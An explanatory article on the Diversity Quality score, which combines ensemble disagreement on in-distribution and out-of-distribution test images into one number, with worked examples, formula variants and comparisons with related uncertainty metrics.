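# Scoring ensembles with one number for in-distribution agreement and out-of-distribution uncertainty

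## Ensembles, disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble is a group of machine learning models that each make a prediction for the same input, and the user averages their predictions. Each model is a member, and M is the number of members. Engineers long used ensembles simply to make fewer errors, but disagreement among the members can also be a sign that an input is unlike the training data. For this second use, the members should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. In *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), Arthur Thuy and Dries Benoit of Ghent University combined measures of both into one number, the Diversity Quality (DQ) score. The score does not measure whether the members' predictions are correct.

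### What a classifier puts out

Thuy and Benoit consider a factory where a camera photographs industrial parts and a neural network identifies them. Suppose the network has learned to recognize five parts. It computes five scores for each image, and a final step called the softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all five. The probabilities are positive and add up to one, for example 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. The predicted label is the part with the highest probability, here the first, and that probability, 0.90, is the confidence.

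A network trained on five parts has no output for "none of these", so when an unknown part is under the camera, it still gives the five known parts probabilities that sum to one. Those probabilities don't reliably become more even. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) warns that people often misread softmax probabilities as a measure of how far to trust the model, and sketches what goes wrong. Far from the training data, the scores are extrapolations, and the softmax turns a wide gap between them into near certainty. With two classes, a gap of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995, even if the gap is accidental.

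### New parts and new light

To test the classifier, its makers hold back some images of the five parts, taken under the same conditions as the training images. These form the in-distribution (ID) test set. The images in an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set come from a different distribution and can differ from the training images in two ways.

If the factory starts making a sixth part, images of it show a semantic shift. They belong to none of the trained classes, so every label the network can give is wrong. If someone replaces the lamps and one of the five old parts is photographed in harsh side light, the image shows a covariate shift. The pixels have changed but the class has not, and the network may well name the part correctly. Thuy and Benoit use nearly the same example, but they reserve "OOD" for the new part and call the relit one "shifted". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*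 (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses the broader definition, in which both are OOD.

A warning's usefulness depends on which shift caused it. The system should withhold the label and call a person when the part is new, but an alarm on a known part under changed lighting may discard a correct answer. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that the leading detectors of the time relied so heavily on covariate shift that they could easily flag known classes in changed conditions.

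Formal definitions are less settled than the examples suggest. Yang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs, and semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels, which also changes P(X) (a new part also looks new). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) likewise ties semantic shift to the arrival of new classes. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, also use the term this way, but their formula holds P(X) fixed and changes only the relation between input and label, so it cannot describe a new part. They point out, more convincingly, that the two shifts often occur together, as when a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection receives pictures from Places, a collection of scenes.

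### How to build the members

The standard construction is the deep ensemble of Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Take one network design and make M copies, each with its own random starting weights. Train every copy independently on the whole training set, shuffled differently for each. Then, for a new input x, average the M probability vectors:

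p̄(y | x) = (1/M) · [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

The ensemble's label is the class with the largest entry in this average, which is not always the class most members predict. With two classes, if two members give class A 0.55 and a third gives class B 0.95, the average is 0.38 for A and 0.62 for B, so the ensemble's label is B.

Networks with identical designs and identical data end up different because the training loss has very many low points, and the random start and the shuffling of the data determine which one a network reaches. Networks at different low points tend to have similar error rates but make different mistakes. Older ensemble methods added variety by giving each member a random resample of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. On ImageNet, their error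 rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the gain came from the first five. The memory and the computation needed for training and prediction grow in proportion to M, the number of networks.

Three cheaper constructions recur in the literature on the DQ score.

*BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) keeps one shared weight matrix W per layer and gives each member i two short vectors, rᵢ and sᵢ, whose outer product rescales W entry by entry: Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢsᵢᵀ). With four members, a ResNet-32, a common image network, needs 10% more parameters than a single network, while four separate networks would need 300% more. All M members run in one pass over M copies of the input, so the time saved depends on hardware that can process the copies in parallel.

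*Snapshot Ensembles* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to get M networks from one training run by varying the size of the training steps in cycles. As the steps shrink, the network settles into a low point of the loss, and the program saves a copy. A sudden return to large steps then moves the network away, towards another low point. The user must still store and run all M networks.

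Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues introduced the multi-input multi-output (MIMO) ensemble in *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (2020). It is one network with M input slots and M outputs. During training, each slot receives a different random image and each output learns to label the image from its own slot, so nearly independent subnetworks form inside the shared weights. At prediction time, every slot receives the same image, and a single pass produces M predictions.

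MC Dropout makes an ensemble from one trained network by running it several times, with a random selection of its units switched off each time, and averaging the outputs.

In multiples of a single network, the nominal costs are these:

| Construction | Training | Prediction | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | M | M |
| Batch ensemble | somewhat over 1 | somewhat over 1, on parallel hardware | slightly over 1 |
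| MIMO ensemble | somewhat over 1 | slightly over 1 | slightly over 1 |
| MC Dropout | 1 | one per random pass | 1 |

Efficient ensemble methods may reduce disagreement between members. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, identifies this as the recurring difficulty of such methods, because members that share parameters have less room to differ. The problem is most pronounced in the batch ensemble. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained four such members on handwritten digits and found that they gave nearly identical predictions even on unfamiliar images, so disagreement between them would be little help in detecting those images. They used small networks and short training, and grant that larger models can narrow the gap to deep ensembles.

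### Splitting the uncertainty

An ensemble's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, if two parts look the same from above, more photographs from above won't help tell them apart. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data can reduce it. It should be high for inputs unlike the training data, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs should measure it separately from aleatoric uncertainty.

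The usual way to separate the two rests on entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability vector p spreads over K classes:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability (a class with probability 0 contributes nothing) and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all classes are equally likely. That maximum is 1 bit for two classes and 2.32 bits for five. Thuy and Benoit take the split itself from Depeweg and colleagues, who set it out in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017):

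- total uncertainty = the entropy of the mean prediction, H(p̄)
- aleatoric uncertainty = the mean of the members' own entropies, (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)
- epistemic uncertainty = total minus aleatoric

Thuy and Benoit illustrate it with four members and two classes.

| Case | Probability each member gives the first class | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain and agreed | 1 from each | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
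| All at 50/50 | 0.5 from each | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certain but split | 1 from two, 0 from two | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When all four members are certain and agree, every entropy is 0. When all four predict 50/50, their mean is also 50/50. The mean and each member then have an entropy of 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. When the members are certain but split evenly, the mean still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's entropy is 0, so the full bit is epistemic. The total entropy is the same in the last two cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own.

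Researchers disagree about how well the aleatoric and epistemic components match their names. Wimmer and colleagues, in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), argue that neither the separate quantities nor their addition is suitable for evaluating predictive uncertainty. One known weakness is that the epistemic component stays small when ensemble members differ but each makes a vague prediction. Gillis and Trappenberg still use the split but call it a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as aleatoric under one model and epistemic under another.

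### Disagreement between labels

The DQ score uses disagreement, which Thuy and Benoit call diversity, instead of these entropies. Disagreement is a cruder measure because it uses only the predicted labels and ignores the probabilities behind them. It is the fraction of test points on which a member's label differs from the ensemble's, averaged over the members. A member whose label differs from the ensemble's on 30 of 1,000 images has a disagreement of 0.03.

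Ensemble members can disagree on the label when epistemic uncertainty is low, and agree on it when epistemic uncertainty is much higher. If three of four members predict (0.6, 0.4) and the fourth predicts (0.4, 0.6), the mean is (0.55, 0.45). One member in four disagrees with the ensemble's label, but the epistemic uncertainty is only 0.02 bits. If the three instead predict (1, 0) and the fourth predicts (0, 1), one in four still disagrees, but the epistemic uncertainty is 0.81 bits. If two members predict (1, 0) and two predict (0.51, 0.49), all four choose the same label, yet the epistemic uncertainty is 0.30 bits.

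Papers define "disagreement" with different formulas, so their figures may not be comparable. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define it as the sum of the members' Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of the distance between two probability vectors) from the mean prediction, which equals exactly M times the epistemic uncertainty above. Zamyatin and colleagues count label differences between pairs of members. In the three-against-one example, three of the six pairs differ, which gives 0.5, whereas comparing each member with the ensemble's label gives 0.25.

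A single network's mean prediction is its only prediction, so the entropy difference is always zero, and there is only one label, so labels cannot differ. A user can still rank inputs by the network's total uncertainty. Whether disagreement between ensemble members identifies unfamiliar inputs better than this ranking does has to be tested experimentally.

### Four terms for judging uncertainty

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty value separates OOD from ID inputs. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher value than a random ID input, with ties counting as half. For example, if three ID images have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and two OOD images have 0.4 and 0.9, the OOD image has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect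 separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the images it labels with confidence 0.8 should be labeled correctly. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is separate from accuracy. With two equally common classes, a classifier that gives each class a probability of 0.5 on every image is perfectly calibrated but useless. Under semantic shift, no label is right, so any confidence above zero is too high.

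Coverage and selective risk apply when the system may decline to answer. The user sets an uncertainty threshold, the system accepts predictions that fall below it, and a person handles the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions are accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If the system accepts 80 of 100 images and gets 4 of the 80 wrong, coverage is 0.8 and selective risk is 4/80, or 0.05, not 4/100. A lower threshold reduces coverage and, if more uncertain predictions are wrong more often, also reduces selective risk.

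## Why separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs are hard to compare

The usual measures of a classifier compare its predictions with true labels. Accuracy is the share of labels it gets right. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p over the test images, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true class. An image adds 0.11 to the sum if p was 0.9 and 4.61 if p was 0.01, so confident mistakes raise NLL the most.

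Neither NLL nor accuracy can compare models on the factory's sixth part, because there is no p for it and every model's accuracy is zero. Thuy and Benoit therefore report NLL only on the ID test set. Both measures still work under covariate shift. On new parts, a tester can instead check whether the model's uncertainty rises, using other metrics such as AUROC.

Most papers therefore report two sets of figures. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025), a typical example, reports accuracy, NLL and calibration error, among others, for ID data, and AUROC and the related AUPR for telling ID from OOD data. These figures have no common unit, so whether half a point of accuracy is worth two points of AUROC depends on how much harm errors and missed warnings cause. Usually, no single method is best in every comparison. Even within OOD detection, Zhang,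 Yang and colleagues (2023) compared nearly 40 methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* and found none that was always best across data sets.

### A ranking that turns upside down

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, built a small artificial example in which two common scores rank three methods in opposite orders. Each input is a single number. Three ID classes form bell curves centred on −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs form a narrow bell on top of the third class. All three methods use the same optimal classifier, so their ID accuracy is identical. They differ only in which inputs they reject first:

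- A rejects inputs that are much likelier under the OOD distribution than under the ID distribution.
- C rejects inputs that the classifier is likely to mislabel.
- B uses a weighted sum of the two quantities.

The second score, OSCR (open-set classification rate), is the area under a curve that plots the share of ID inputs classified correctly against the share of OOD inputs accepted.

| Method | AUROC | OSCR |
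|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The classifier rarely errs near 3, so C accepts inputs there, including the OOD ones. A rejects inputs in that region, including many ID inputs that the classifier would have labeled correctly. Neither winner is necessarily the best choice in practice. When Franc and colleagues required a system to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs, C could not meet both requirements, and B had a lower error rate than A on accepted ID inputs (14.3% against 15.7%).

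The printed distributions give C an AUROC of about 0.36, not 0.76, so the example's exact values are doubtful, though 0.36 would widen the gap between A and C. The reversal also depends on how OSCR is calculated. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), which introduced OSCR, divides the number of ID inputs that are accepted and correctly labelled by the number of all ID inputs, whereas Franc and colleagues divide it by the number of accepted ID inputs. If a system accepts 50 of 100 ID images and labels 48 of them correctly, the original rate is 0.48 and theirs is 0.96, so their version doesn't penalise a method for rejecting ID inputs. Under the original definition, the printed distributions would put A ahead of C on both scores.

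Conflicts also occur with real images. Franc and colleagues tested six existing detectors on two ID data sets, each with three OOD sets, and the detector with the best AUROC never had the best OSCR. With handwritten digits as ID and letters as OOD, the plain softmax confidence had the lowest AUROC (0.936) and the highest OSCR (0.996), while a detector called ViM had the highest AUROC (0.983) and the lowest OSCR (0.990). But the OSCR values are so close that a user might reasonably ignore them and choose ViM.

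Areas under OSCR curves may not be comparable across methods. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) points out that some classifiers give many inputs a probability that rounds to 1. No threshold can then bring the share of accepted OOD inputs close to zero, so the curve covers a shorter range than those of other methods.

### More accurate, but worse at ranking its errors

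A change in training can produce a similar conflict. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two image networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained one in the standard way and the other with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and mixes their labels. CutMix raised accuracy from 77.32% to 77.81% and improved the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits as OOD. But it also raised AURC, the area under the risk–coverage curve, from 0.062 to 0.069 on the ID test set. AURC averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

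A more accurate classifier can have a worse AURC because AURC also depends on how the errors rank by confidence. Suppose one classifier labels 77 of 100 images correctly, and its 23 errors are its 23 least confident predictions. A second classifier labels 78 correctly, but its errors are spread evenly over all levels of confidence. A user who accepts the more confident half of the predictions gets no errors from the first classifier and about 11 from the second.

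The evidence for this particular conflict is thin. Li and colleagues trained each network three times, and CutMix's AURC had a standard deviation of 0.007, as large as the difference. The gain in OOD detection came from one detector, KLM, on one OOD set. With plain softmax confidence, averaged over several OOD sets, CutMix lowered AUROC from 80.8% to 77.7% on images similar to the training data ("near OOD") and from 79.3% to 76.5% on very different ones ("far OOD"). *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) raises the more general possibility that metrics rank methods inconsistently partly because test sets are finite, a cause that earlier studies had neglected, so some apparent trade-offs may just be noise.

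### The case for one number

Thuy and Benoit's DQ score addresses a narrower conflict, between the goals of low disagreement on the ID set and high disagreement on the OOD set. One of their two reasons for merging the two figures is that reading them separately is "mentally demanding and prone to error". They don't test this claim on anyone, and two columns of figures seem manageable for the five models in their study. The claim is more plausible for a search over hundreds of configurations.

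A better reason for combining the scores is that anyone who picks a model from two metrics applies a weighting, whether or not they state it. Suppose one ensemble has a disagreement of 0.02 on familiar inputs and 0.50 on unfamiliar ones, and another has 0.06 and 0.60. An engineer who picks the second has decided that 0.10 more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs is worth accepting 0.04 more on familiar ones. A colleague with the same figures may decide the opposite. Others can check these decisions only if the weighting is recorded, as it is in a formula with a stated weight.

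A training program that keeps only one saved copy of a network also needs a single ranking to pick the best copy. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best copy depends on the metric. In one of the paper's training runs, different validation metrics reached their best values at different points. The paper's software library can save a separate best copy for each metric, but the user still has to choose among them.

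### The case for a table

Readers can use a table to discard some methods without any weighting. Lafage and colleagues compared versions of a vision transformer, a type of image network, on ImageNet. One version, the packed ensemble, fits several smaller members into one network.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | AURC (%, lower is better) | AUROC, far OOD (%) | AUROC, near OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
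| Single network | 80.67 | 5.00 | 90.75 | 77.96 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.19 | 4.44 | 92.05 | 78.76 |
| Packed ensemble | 79.23 | 5.48 | 89.84 | 76.38 |
| MIMO ensemble | 80.59 | 4.84 | 89.13 | 78.05 |

The packed ensemble is worse than the single network in every column, so no weighting of the columns could rank it higher. The deep ensemble is best in every column, although its calibration error, which the table omits, was slightly higher than the single network's. The choice of weights only affects how the single network compares with the MIMO ensemble, which is better on AURC and near OOD but worse on accuracy and far OOD.

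When one model is better on every metric, a sensible single score will agree with the table. A single score adds something only when each model is better on some metrics and worse on others, and then the ranking depends on how the metrics are weighted. The reader also can no longer see why a model won. Lafage and colleagues also tested ensembles that label every pixel of synthetic driving scenes. BatchEnsemble had the best false positive rate at 95% recall, a standard OOD metric (48.0%, against 51.4% for the deep ensemble), but the worst segmentation, with a mean overlap between predicted and true regions of 64.9% against 74.9%. Averaging the two metrics would give BatchEnsemble an unremarkable score and hide both results.

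Current toolkits mostly keep the metrics separate. Torch-Uncertainty has 26 metrics in seven categories, including calibration, selective classification, OOD detection and diversity. Disagreement is one of the 26, but none combines ID and OOD results as the DQ score does. The closest feature is a function that saves a network based on a combination of validation metrics. The newer package *probly* (2026) also treats selective prediction and OOD detection as separate tasks. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend using several metrics because good calibration on ID data is a weak predictor of behavior under shift. Even Thuy and Benoit make their final comparison on a chart that plots ID accuracy against the DQ score and uses the size of each point to show the amount of computation.

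The table is better for reporting results because a reader can compute any single score from it but can't recover the table from the score. A single score is still useful for automatic selection and for users who can defend a particular weighting.

### What a single score must do

A single score should reflect whether in-distribution predictions are correct. Agreement between members is not enough, because eight members that give an image the same wrong label agree perfectly. If the system can reject inputs, overall accuracy is not quite enough either, because A, B and C in the artificial example have the same accuracy but make different numbers of errors on the inputs they accept.

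A score should reflect OOD warnings that a user can act on, so it should depend on how many OOD inputs exceed a threshold that most ID inputs stay below. Average disagreement can hide this number. Suppose that two of five members differ from the ensemble's label on every OOD image. The average disagreement is 0.4, and if ID images rarely cause that much disagreement, a threshold can catch every OOD image. If instead four of five members differ on half of the OOD images and none differ on the other half, the average is still 0.4, but half of the OOD images trigger no warning.

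A combined score should come with a statement of how it weights ID and OOD inputs. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024), for instance, adds the error rate on accepted ID inputs, multiplied by 1 − α, to the share of OOD inputs accepted, multiplied by α, and requires the system to accept a minimum share of ID inputs. The user chooses α and the minimum. In a score computed on a pooled test set, the mix of images determines the weighting. Thuy and Benoit's test sets contain 1,500 ID and 3,000 OOD images, so in a pooled error rate the unfamiliar parts would count twice as much as the familiar ones, regardless of how often each occurs in the factory.

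**A score should allow comparison across ensemble sizes and with single models.** The ensemble's label is normally the label of at least one member, so average disagreement with it is about 0.5 for two members that never agree, but can reach 0.875 for eight members that all differ. Thuy and Benoit give a single network a DQ score of zero, yet the single network in the table above separated far-OOD images from ID images better than the MIMO ensemble did. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) divides an ensemble's uncertainty into disagreement among its members and the average uncertainty of the individual members. A score based only on disagreement omits the second part, which a single network also has. Gillis and Trappenberg advise comparing methods at equal computing budgets where possible, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes from M times as much training.

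## Computing the Diversity Quality score

To compute the DQ score, a tester needs an ensemble and two sets of test images, one ID and one OOD. The calculation has six steps:

1. Run every member on every ID image and store the probability it gives each class.
2. For each image, average the members' probabilities.
3. Take the class with the highest average as the ensemble's label, and each member's own most probable class as that member's label.
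4. For each member, count the images on which its label differs from the ensemble's, and divide by the number of images. The average of these fractions over the M members is IDD, the disagreement on the ID set.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with the OOD images to get OODD.
6. Combine the two:

DQ₁ = 2 · (1 − IDD) · OODD / ((1 − IDD) + OODD)

The score uses 1 − IDD, the share of agreement, so that higher is better for both terms. It ranges from 0 to 1. Each disagreement is a fraction of its own test set, so doubling the number of OOD images does not give them more weight, whereas it would in a pooled error rate.

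### A calculation by hand

Suppose four members sort images into parts A, B and C, and give these probabilities for one OOD image:

| | A | B | C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| Member 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | B |
| Member 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | C |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.225 | A |

The ensemble's label is A. Members 3 and 4 differ from it, so the disagreement on this image is 0.50. It appears as image 5 in the full test, which has four images in each set:

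| Image | Set | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Ensemble | Members that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ID | A | A | A | A | A | none |
| 2 | ID | B | B | B | B | B | none |
| 3 | ID | C | C | C | A | C | 4 |
| 4 | ID | A | A | A | A | A | none |
| 5 | OOD | A | A | B | C | A | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | OOD | B | B | B | B | B | none |
| 7 | OOD | C | A | C | C | C | 2 |
| 8 | OOD | A | B | B | C | B | 1 and 4 |

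On the ID set, member 4 differs on one image in four and the others never differ. Their disagreements are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, so IDD is 0.0625. On the OOD set the disagreements are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, so OODD is 0.3125. The score is then

DQ₁ = 2 · 0.9375 · 0.3125 / (0.9375 + 0.3125) = 0.469

### Why a harmonic mean

DQ₁ is the harmonic mean of 1 − IDD and OODD, which means that its reciprocal is the average of their reciprocals:

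1/DQ₁ = ½ · [1/(1 − IDD) + 1/OODD]

When either term is close to zero, its reciprocal is very large, which brings the score close to zero. For example, an ensemble of eight identical copies of one network has IDD = 0 and OODD = 0. Its members agree on every image, familiar or unfamiliar, so disagreement cannot be used to detect the unfamiliar ones. The arithmetic mean of the two terms, 1 and 0, would be 0.5 even though the ensemble is useless for this purpose, whereas the harmonic mean is 0. The score is also 0 at the other extreme, where the members differ from the ensemble on every image of both sets.

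Thuy and Benoit give this as an advantage of the score, and also argue that the harmonic mean suits ratios best. The second argument is weaker. They compare DQ₁ with the F₁ score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that deserved a flag) and recall (the share of deserving items that the system flagged). Precision and recall have the same numerator, the number of correct flags, so F₁ simplifies to a ratio of counts. The two parts of DQ₁ come from different images and share no count. The geometric mean also falls to zero when either term does, so that property is not unique to the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is stricter, though, since the geometric mean would give a higher score of 0.54 in the hand calculation.

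Thuy and Benoit also describe the harmonic mean as giving IDD and OODD equal weight. The formula treats the two terms alike, but a change in the smaller one affects the score more. In the hand calculation, raising OODD by 0.01 adds about 0.011 to the score, while lowering IDD by 0.01 adds about 0.001.

### The weighted form

A user who cares more about one of the two terms can set a positive number β:

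DQ_β = (1 + β²) · (1 − IDD) · OODD / (β² · (1 − IDD) + OODD)

With β = 1, this is DQ₁. Thuy and Benoit describe OODD as β times as important as IDD, so β = 2 favors the OOD set and β = 0.5 favors the ID set. But the formula squares β, so 1/OODD gets β² times the weight of 1/(1 − IDD). With β = 2, the weights are four fifths and one fifth. As β approaches 0, the score approaches 1 − IDD, and as β approaches infinity, it approaches OODD.

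A larger β moves the score towards OODD, so the score can rise or fall. In the hand calculation, OODD is the smaller term, so β = 2 lowers the score from 0.469 to 0.361 and β = 0.5 raises it to 0.670. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same β, but any value can be used to rank ensembles.

### The example in the authors' software

Thuy and Benoit published the calculation as part of a Python package called reject. The documentation page, reject's *Diversity Quality (DQ) score*, has an example with ten members, ten classes and 1,000 images in each set, all with randomly generated predictions. The members' disagreements range from 0.398 to 0.452 on the ID set and from 0.625 to 0.676 on the OOD set. The averages and the scores are:

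| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| IDD | 0.4265 |
| OODD | 0.6576 |
| DQ₁ | 0.6127 |
| DQ_β with β = 2 | 0.6389 |
| DQ_β with β = 0.5 | 0.5886 |

You can check the main result by hand by putting the two averages into the formula, which gives 2 · 0.5735 · 0.6576 / 1.2311 = 0.6127. Here OODD is larger than 1 − IDD, so β = 2 raises the score. The data are artificial. An IDD of 0.43 would be very poor for a real classifier, because a typical member would disagree with the ensemble on more than four in ten in-distribution images.

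Running the example may give slightly different numbers because the program draws new random data. Another build of reject's *Diversity Quality (DQ) score*, with the same package version, has an IDD of 0.4279, an OODD of 0.6587 and a DQ₁ of 0.6124. With β = 2, its DQ score is 0.6393.

The function takes an array of probabilities ordered by image, then member, then class. The example array is 1,000 by 10 by 10, so a user who swapped members and classes could not tell from its shape. The user also has to keep every member's probabilities, because the ensemble's average doesn't show which members disagreed.

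### Members against the ensemble or against each other

The package documentation defines the measure as the fraction of test points on which "predictions of ensemble members disagree", and only the next sentence makes clear that the comparison is with the averaged prediction. A programmer who stopped at the definition could reasonably compare the members in pairs, or count every image on which any two members differ. For the eight images above, the three readings give very different scores:

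| What counts as disagreement | IDD | OODD | DQ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member differs from the ensemble | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.47 |
| Two members of a pair differ | 0.125 | 0.542 | 0.67 |
| Any members differ | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.75 |

Pairwise comparison is common. The library of Lafage and colleagues uses it, and its documentation page, TorchUncertainty's *Disagreement*, has a formula that needs only the number of votes n_c for each class c:

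pairwise disagreement = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (M(M − 1))

Image 5 has the votes A, A, B and C. Two of the four members differ from the ensemble's label, which gives 0.50. Five of the six pairs differ, which gives 0.83. The pairwise figure is usually higher, but not always. If three members vote A and the fourth is so confident in B that the averaged prediction is B, three of the four members differ from the ensemble (0.75) but only three of the six pairs differ (0.50).

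The choice between measuring disagreement against the ensemble and measuring it between pairs of members can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that one four-member ensemble splits three to one on every OOD image, and the ensemble's label matches the majority. A second splits two to two on 52% of the images, with the ensemble's label matching one side, and is unanimous on the rest. The second has the higher OODD when measured against the ensemble (0.26 against 0.25), but the first has the higher OODD when measured in pairs (0.50 against 0.35). If the two ensembles had equal IDD, their DQ scores would rank them in the same order as their OODD.

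The computation also needs a rule for breaking ties. In TorchUncertainty's example, one of three members gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each, while the other two members predict the second class. The printed result is right only if the tied member's vote goes to the first class. If it went to the second, the disagreement would be zero. Exact ties are rare in real network outputs but easy to create in a handwritten test.

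### How the ensemble gets its label

Unlike pairwise comparison, comparison with the ensemble gives a result that depends on how the programmer forms the average. Suppose member 3 becomes more confident about image 5 and gives B a probability of 0.8 and the other classes 0.1 each. The average is now 0.375 for A and 0.425 for B, so the ensemble's label changes to B. Three members now differ from the ensemble instead of two, and the disagreement rises from 0.50 to 0.75, although no member has changed its vote.

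The DQ score takes the ensemble's label from the mean of the members' softmax probabilities. Some programs instead average the logits, the raw scores before the softmax, which can change the label. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) give a two-class example in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*. Three members have logits of 3, 3 and −7, where a positive logit means the first class. The mean logit is negative, so the ensemble's label is the second class and two of the three members differ from it. The corresponding probabilities of the first class are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.001. Their mean is 0.63, so the label is the first class and only one member differs. The softmax limits how far a single extreme member can move the average.

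Recalibration can have the same effect. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. This doesn't change any member's label, but Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) point out in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that it can change the ensemble's label. If the three logits above are divided by 5, the mean probability of the first class falls from 0.63 to just under 0.5, and the disagreement rises from one third to two thirds. A constant of 5 is large, but the example is a reason to compute DQ scores on the version of the model that will be used.

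### Scoring the averages or averaging the scores

The package can also return a DQ score for each member, computed from that member's own two disagreements. In the documentation's example, the ten members' scores range from 0.584 to 0.635 and average 0.6125. The ensemble's score is 0.6127 because the function averages the members' disagreements before applying the formula.

Averaging 1 − IDD and OODD across members before taking the harmonic mean gives a score at least as high as averaging the members' individual scores, because the harmonic mean is concave. The two results are equal only if the ratio of 1 − IDD to OODD is the same for every member. In the hand calculation, members 1 to 3 score 0.40 each and member 4 scores 0.60, so their average is 0.45, while the ensemble scores 0.469.

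The gap grows when the members are uneven. For example, a member that always predicts the ensemble's label scores 0, while one with a disagreement of 0.4 on the ID set and 0.8 on the OOD set scores 0.69. Averaging the two members' scores gives 0.34, but computing one score from their average disagreements gives 0.53. Snapshot ensembles tend to be uneven because the copies saved early in training differ from the rest much more than the later ones do. Anyone who reports a DQ score for such an ensemble should state which method they used.

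### Labels or probabilities

A member's confidence affects the DQ score only through its influence on the ensemble's label. Epistemic uncertainty, the entropy difference defined earlier, does reflect confidence. Fredsgaard and Schmidt use it as their measure of diversity, and Zamyatin and colleagues also report it, calling it Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The entropy difference has to be divided by its maximum before it is used in the DQ formula, because that maximum is not 1. The maximum is the logarithm of the number of members or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. Zamyatin and colleagues trained a deep ensemble of four members on ten classes of photographs and measured an entropy difference of 0.037 on the ID test set and 0.277 on pictures of house numbers. If they used natural logarithms, the maximum is ln 4, or 1.39, the rescaled values are 0.03 and 0.20, and the DQ score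 is 0.33. A score computed this way is not comparable with one based on labels.

The entropy difference also depends on how confident the ensemble is, not only on how far apart its members are. For two classes and members with similar logits, Bernardino and Aparicio show that it is approximately ½ · p̄(1 − p̄) · σ², where p̄ is the mean probability of one class and σ² is the variance of the logits. With σ² = 0.25, this is 0.031 (in natural-log units) when p̄ is 0.5, but only 0.006, about a fifth as much, when p̄ is 0.95. Label disagreement has a sharper version of this property, since it is zero whenever all members are on the same side of 0.5, regardless of their spread.

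### No true labels

The function that computes the DQ score takes only two arrays of predictions. The documentation's example also generates true labels for both sets, but the score doesn't use them. If image 3 in the hand calculation really shows part A, member 4 was the only one to identify it correctly, and the score is still 0.469. The tool in `reject` that simulates handing uncertain cases to a person does require true labels, because it counts correct and incorrect predictions.

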